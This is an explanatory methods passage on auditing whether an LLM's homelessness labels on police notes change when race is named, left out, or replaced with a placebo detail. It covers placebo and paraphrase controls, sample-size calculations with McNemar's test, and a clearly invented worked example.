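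An audit also needs an edit that should change the label, to show that the audit can detect a real effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger model's changed. For a homelessness label, the auditor could add "he stated he had nowhere to stay".

### Adding an irrelevant detail

Naming a race adds a little detail to the description of the man on the bench. To find out whether any added detail would have the same effect, the auditor can use a placebo, a detail that has nothing to do with housing, such as height ("A tall male asleep on a bench"). Height is safer than handedness, because an officer would hardly know whether a sleeping man was left-handed, and the model might react to the oddness. Testing several different details is better than testing one.

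If the model is uncertain when a description gives little detail, adding "tall" should lower the flag rate as adding "Black" or "White" does. If it responds to race in particular, "tall" should leave the rate almost unchanged. A drop could also mean that any extra adjective can change the label, so the auditor should check whether most of the flags that disappeared had been inconclusive, as the uncertainty explanation predicts.

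The closest published example is in *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026). Researchers inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" at the same place in the same texts and measured how the F1 score of five models changed. F1 combines two kinds of accuracy: how many true cases a model finds and how many of its positive answers are right. The average changes were:

| Added word | Change in F1 | Change beyond "standing" |
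|---|---|---|
| standing | −0.008 | – |
| White | +0.025 | +0.033 |
| Black | +0.102 | +0.110 |

Simply adding a word did not explain the effects of the two race words. Those effects also differed, so an equal effect of mentioning either race would not explain them either. The control is limited because it used only one placebo word.

Other researchers have used placebos in the description of the person the model is asked to imitate. In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o and Claude rate how offensive or polite texts were on a five-point scale. Some prompts gave the person's gender, race, age, occupation and education. Others gave placebo details, which were the person's height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something they enjoyed.

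Adding demographic details to the prompt changed GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points for offensiveness and 0.25 for politeness. Some placebo details changed ratings more than demographic ones did, especially for offensiveness. But no particular height or colour had a consistent effect, and Schäfer and colleagues conclude that only the demographic changes were systematic. They ran each experiment once and averaged the changes without regard to direction, so noise could account for much of the placebo effect.

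*Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?* (2024) compared culturally relevant cues with irrelevant ones in four models. The answers of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo varied significantly with both kinds, while GPT-4's did not. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes that irrelevant details about an assigned persona should not affect performance, and measures the largest loss that any such detail causes. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that *Principled Personas* found losses of up to 30 percentage points from details such as names and colour preferences. Taking the worst of many details exaggerates the loss, because some will look harmful by chance.

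These persona studies show that irrelevant details can change a model's answers, but not how often this happens when the detail describes someone in a police note.

*When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) uses 20 random-word substitutions per text as the control, each the same length as the demographic swap. The swap "wins" if it changes the answer and at least one random substitution does not. A win rate above 55% counts as evidence of a targeted effect. Because a swap that leaves the answer unchanged cannot win, swaps must change more than 55% of answers to pass. This test could not detect a three-point gap like the one in Boston.

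### Looking at individual notes

In the first of the remaining tests, the auditor counts positive and inconclusive labels separately. If the extra flags are mostly inconclusive, that would suggest hesitation.

For each note, the auditor then checks whether the rate for the unspecified version falls between the lowest and highest rates for the named races, as it must if the model is filling in a race. Ten runs are too few for this check, because a rate near 50% would have a standard error of 16 percentage points, compared with 5 points for 100 runs.

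Most notes get the same label each time, so running every version of every note 100 times would be wasteful. The auditor can pick borderline notes from an earlier batch, then measure their rates in new runs so that regression to the mean doesn't bias the results.

Finally, people who don't know what the audit is about label a sample of the versions, each seeing only one version of a given note. If their labels change when the model's do, the edit may have altered the evidence about housing. If their labels stay the same, the model is responding to something they consider irrelevant, and their labels suggest which of the model's is right.

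The auditor should mix all the notes where the model's label changed with a similar number where it didn't. A random sample would be inefficient, because ordinary disagreement between coders could easily hide a three-point gap.

### What each explanation predicts

In this table, "gap" means the difference between the unspecified version and the named groups, except in the last column, where it means the difference between named groups.

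| Test | Artefact or misread wording | Hesitation | Mention effect | Filling in | Differential treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun unchanged texts | Gap exceeds noise | Gap exceeds noise | Gap exceeds noise | Gap exceeds noise | Gap exceeds noise |
| Compare named groups | Alike | Alike | Alike | Differ in some notes | Differ |
| Leave race out in several ways | Gap depends on wording | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap remains |
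| Paraphrase | May shift the rate as much as removing race | Little change | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Add an irrelevant detail | May change the rate | Lowers the rate | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Separate the labels | Either kind changes | Extra flags are inconclusive | Either kind changes | Either kind changes | Either kind changes |
| Check the range for each note | Can be outside | Can be outside | Outside in some notes | Always inside | Does not apply |
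| Blind human labels | May change too | Stay the same | Stay the same | Stay the same | Stay the same |

### How many notes does the audit need?

The calculation depends on how often the label changes in each direction. If *a* is the share of notes flagged only in the unspecified version and *b* is the share flagged only in the named version, the gap is *a* − *b*. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the notes whose label changes and checks whether they split evenly between the two directions.

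For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, the approximate number of notes is:

n = [1.96 √(a + b) + 0.84 √(a + b − (a − b)²)]² / (a − b)²

Suppose 4% of notes change one way and 1% the other, a gap of three points:

1. a + b = 0.05 and a − b = 0.03.
2. 1.96 × √0.05 = 0.438, and 0.84 × √0.0491 = 0.186.
3. n = (0.438 + 0.186)² / 0.03² = 433.

The auditor needs about 430 notes, of which about 17 would change one way and 4 the other. With counts this small, an exact version of the test is safer, but it requires somewhat more notes.

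An audit needs more notes when the classifications are noisy. If the classification changes one way for 6% of notes and the other way for 3%, the gap is still three points, but the audit needs about 780 notes. Testing many comparisons also increases the number needed, because each comparison must meet a stricter significance threshold. At the strictest threshold in the Boston study, about 0.0004, the original example would need about 1,060 notes.

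With 100 notes, the auditor would expect only four changes in one direction and one in the other. Even if all five went in the same direction, the exact test would give a p-value of 0.0625, which is not significant. The Boston regression could detect gaps of two or three points because each race appeared in three versions of every note, and it may also have used all ten labels for each version.

Extra runs make the estimate more precise for those 100 notes, but they add no information about other notes. Suppose that half of the variation in the three-point example comes from randomness between runs and half from real differences between notes. The standard error of the gap would then be:

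| Design | Labels per version | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 notes, one run each | 100 | 2.2 |
| 100 notes, ten runs each | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 100 notes, unlimited runs | unlimited | 1.6 |
| 1,000 notes, one run each | 1,000 | 0.7 |

Detecting a three-point gap with 80% power requires a standard error of about 1.1 points, which 100 notes could not reach with any number of runs. Reruns would help more if randomness caused most of the variation, and less if the model almost always repeated its label.

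A small pilot is also an unreliable guide to sample size. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculated how many cases would produce an expected 25 changed decisions if the patient's description had no effect. They estimated 184 based on four cases and 289 based on sixteen.

### An invented audit from start to finish

An auditor tests a model on 500 police notes about men and counts how many it flags for homelessness. The officers' notes never state race, so the auditor adds either a race or the words "race unknown" to each. After the first results, the auditor adds more versions and, later, more notes:

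| Version | First 500 notes | All 2,200 notes |
|---|---|---|
| "Race unknown" | 175 (35.0%) | not run |
| Race left out | 161 (32.2%) | 704 (32.0%) |
| Black | 156 (31.2%) | 679 (30.9%) |
| White | 154 (30.8%) | 677 (30.8%) |
| Hispanic | 155 (31.0%) | 676 (30.7%) |
| Asian | 155 (31.0%) | 678 (30.8%) |
| "Tall", no race | not run | 702 (31.9%) |

**The first results suggest a mention effect.** The flag rate is almost the same for the four named races, and the rate for "race unknown" is four points above their average. When the auditor reruns the "race unknown" versions, five notes lose their flag and four gain one, so noise hardly changes the total. The model flags 27 notes in the "race unknown" version but not the White version, and does the reverse for 6 (p = 0.0003).

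**A second wording for unstated race changes the explanation.** The model flags 161 notes when race isn't mentioned. Adding "race unknown" raises the total by 14, with 18 notes gaining a flag and 4 losing one (p = 0.004). Most of the changes add a flag, so hesitation is an unlikely explanation. When the auditor tries "race not recorded" instead, the model flags 162 notes. The word "unknown" therefore accounts for about 2.8 of the four points, perhaps because the model interprets it as "unidentified".

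People who each see only one version of a note then label the 18 notes that gained a flag. They label 15 negative in both versions, so most of the extra flags are probably mistakes.

**Testing the remaining 1.2-point difference takes more notes.** If about 4% of labels change, the formula gives a sample of about 2,200 notes. In that sample, 58 notes are flagged only when race is left out and 31 only when the man is described as White (p = 0.004). Adding "tall" lowers the number of flagged notes by only two. The auditor also runs 20 borderline notes 100 times per version. In 12 of them, the flag rate without race is higher than the rate for every named race by more than chance would explain, which rules out filling in as the explanation for those notes. The remaining explanation is a small mention effect.

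Both explanations were partly right. If the police force's real notes never contain the words "race unknown", only the smaller effect matters in practice.

Two effects can also cancel each other out. Suppose a model flags 40% of notes that don't state race. Stating any race lowers the rate by three points, but stating that a man is Black also raises it by three. The model then flags 40% of notes about Black men and 37% of notes about White men. An auditor who compared only the notes about Black men with the notes that don't state race would find no difference and miss the unequal treatment.

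### What the tests cannot settle

Blind labellers can still be biased. If they also associate "race unknown" with homelessness, their labels will change along with the model's, and the auditor may wrongly blame the edit. A biased codebook rule, such as one that treats many possessions as evidence of homelessness, could mislead both people and models in every version of a note.

A model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it chose a label. Relins and colleagues caution that the notes their models wrote before answering may not reveal the true reasoning. The team read some of Llama 8B's mistakes on substance misuse and found that it sometimes treated nervous behaviour as evidence of drug use and sometimes cited alcohol, which the instructions excluded. If a model writes that a man "could not be identified", the auditor should test that reason by changing the wording, as in the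 invented audit.

The tests also show what a model responds to more clearly than they show why. For example, a model that learned in training to be cautious about race would give the same labels in most of the tests as a model that assumes the officer saw the person clearly.

Results may not carry over to another model, as in Boston, or to another prompt or way of indicating race. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using several cues that occur in real use.

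### What a counterfactual audit should publish

Young and Matthews recommend testing every configuration that people will actually use, and Tomar recommends printing each published rate beside a baseline from the same audit. For a test that includes an unspecified version, the report should give:

- the number of notes, how the auditor chose them and how many runs each version received
- the exact wording of every version, with the editing instructions and a sample of edited notes
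- the model version, prompt, settings and dates
- the rates of positive, inconclusive and unusable labels for each version, including the unspecified ones
- the number of labels that changed in each direction for each comparison, with the gap and its confidence interval
- the noise floor for each version and each thing the model looks for
- the gap between every pair of named groups, with the joint test
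- the effects of the paraphrases and irrelevant details, next to the effect of naming a race
- the number of notes checked for filling in, and how many fell outside the range of the named groups
- the blind human labels for each version, and how often the labellers disagreed
- the number of comparisons, the correction used and the smallest gap the audit could reliably have detected
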